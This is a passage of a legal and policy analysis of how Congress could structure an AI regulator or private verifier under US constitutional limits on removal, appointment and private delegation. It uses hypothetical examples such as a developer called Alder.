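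The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. On the same day, it voted 5–4, according to Ballotpedia, to leave in place an order blocking the President's removal of Fed governor Lisa Cook while the case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) attributes the exception to the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would not have. ARI could copy how the Fed examines banks, but Congress probably could not give the AI regulator's leaders the Fed's protection against dismissal.

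Congress can also limit political pressure by requiring Senate confirmation, written reasons and court review. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority, before a commission may act. Suppose an AI commission has five members and needs four to do business. If the President dismisses the two from the other party, the remaining three cannot act until the Senate confirms a replacement. The four-member requirement would discourage such dismissals, but it could also leave nobody able to respond to a dangerous model.

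The decision affects private bodies indirectly. The President can probably now dismiss SEC commissioners at will, which would give the White House influence over an AI body that answered to the SEC. Making that body independent of the SEC would not help much, because it would then lack the public supervision it needs to make binding decisions. A private verifier that only gives opinions is easier to protect from this influence. The President can't dismiss its staff, although the government could still threaten its license.

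Congress might also create a federal testing office that publishes results but has no power over developers. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power from dismissal. The office would probably have to rely on voluntary access or ask another agency to compel access, since courts treat the power to demand records as executive.

Giving the government control of a private board has legal consequences too. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry 2026) argues that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument for the horse racing authority, whose directors the government does not appoint. But if Congress created the AI standards body and let the SEC choose most of its board, a court might well treat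 the body as part of the government. Its directors would then need a valid appointment and could have little protection against dismissal.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board, required fees fund its work, and its staff are outside the federal pay scale. A similar board for AI could offer much of the money and flexibility Hassabis wants without giving developers seats on it.

The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would take office without a Senate vote, which the Constitution allows only for "inferior" officers. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such officers generally cannot make final decisions that no Senate-confirmed superior can review. The bill should therefore let the Secretary of Commerce review the Under Secretary's decisions. Requiring Senate confirmation, as Trahan's November revision does, would be simpler.

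### Four things a verifier might do

No court has ruled on an AI verifier, so the right-hand column below is inference from the earlier cases.

| Act | Settled law | Inference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a breach | A private party may give an agency facts and advice | Lawful, if an official or a court decides on any penalty |
| Judges adequacy | A private party may make recommendations if the agency keeps the decision | Lawful as an opinion; doubtful if an order follows automatically |
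| Blocks a release | A private party with government power must be subordinate to an agency; courts disagree about how much advance control this requires | Probably unlawful unless an official can review the block before it does serious harm |
| Writes a binding test | A private party may draft a rule if an agency can reject or change it | Lawful only if an official has real control over the test |

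A verifier can report that Alder has broken a promise in its framework without using any government power. Getting the evidence raises a harder question. The FRONTIER Act leaves it to the Attorney General to sue for access. If Congress let verifiers issue their own subpoenas, the Fifth Circuit would probably find the same defect it found in the horse racing law.

**Judging adequacy.** If Alder's verifier concludes that a limit of 1 failure in 500 is too loose, that opinion is probably lawful, because the FRONTIER Act leaves any binding response to the government. ARI's refusal to delegate this judgment is therefore a policy choice that the Constitution doesn't seem to require. The danger is that officials might later turn every recommendation into an order without examining it. Five very large developers would produce about ten regular reports a year, few enough for an official to read each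 one and give written reasons.

Suppose Alder's new model would earn $3 million a day, but the standards body fails it and blocks its release. If the SEC takes 120 days to hear the appeal, Alder would lose $360 million in sales before any public official had decided whether the test was fair. A court might distinguish this from *Alpine*, because Alder would stay in business. But a competitor might release a better model during those four months, so a favorable ruling could come too late to help much.

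Congress could solve this by writing the waiting period into the law and having the body supply evidence to an official, who would decide whether to block the release within perhaps ten days of the body's report. Congress would also need to authorize the coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's plan, or let an agency order it, because competitors that simply agreed to hold back their products could face an antitrust suit.

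**Writing a binding test.** The standards body could draft tests for an agency to approve, much as FINRA drafts rules for the SEC, but approval would take time. The FTC, for example, has 60 days after publishing a proposed horse racing rule to approve or reject it. If an AI agency took that long and the body wrote a new test every quarter, each test would be about five months old by the time its replacement took effect.

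Secret questions are harder to reconcile with public rulemaking. The agency could publish and approve the passing score, the subjects and the grading method, while officials with clearance checked the questions. That would probably give the agency enough control, though no court has considered such an arrangement. The agency should also approve the benchmarks that determine which models are covered. Otherwise, a body funded by the largest developers could decide which of their competitors had to take the test, and a court would probably compare that power to the delegation struck down in *Carter Coal*.
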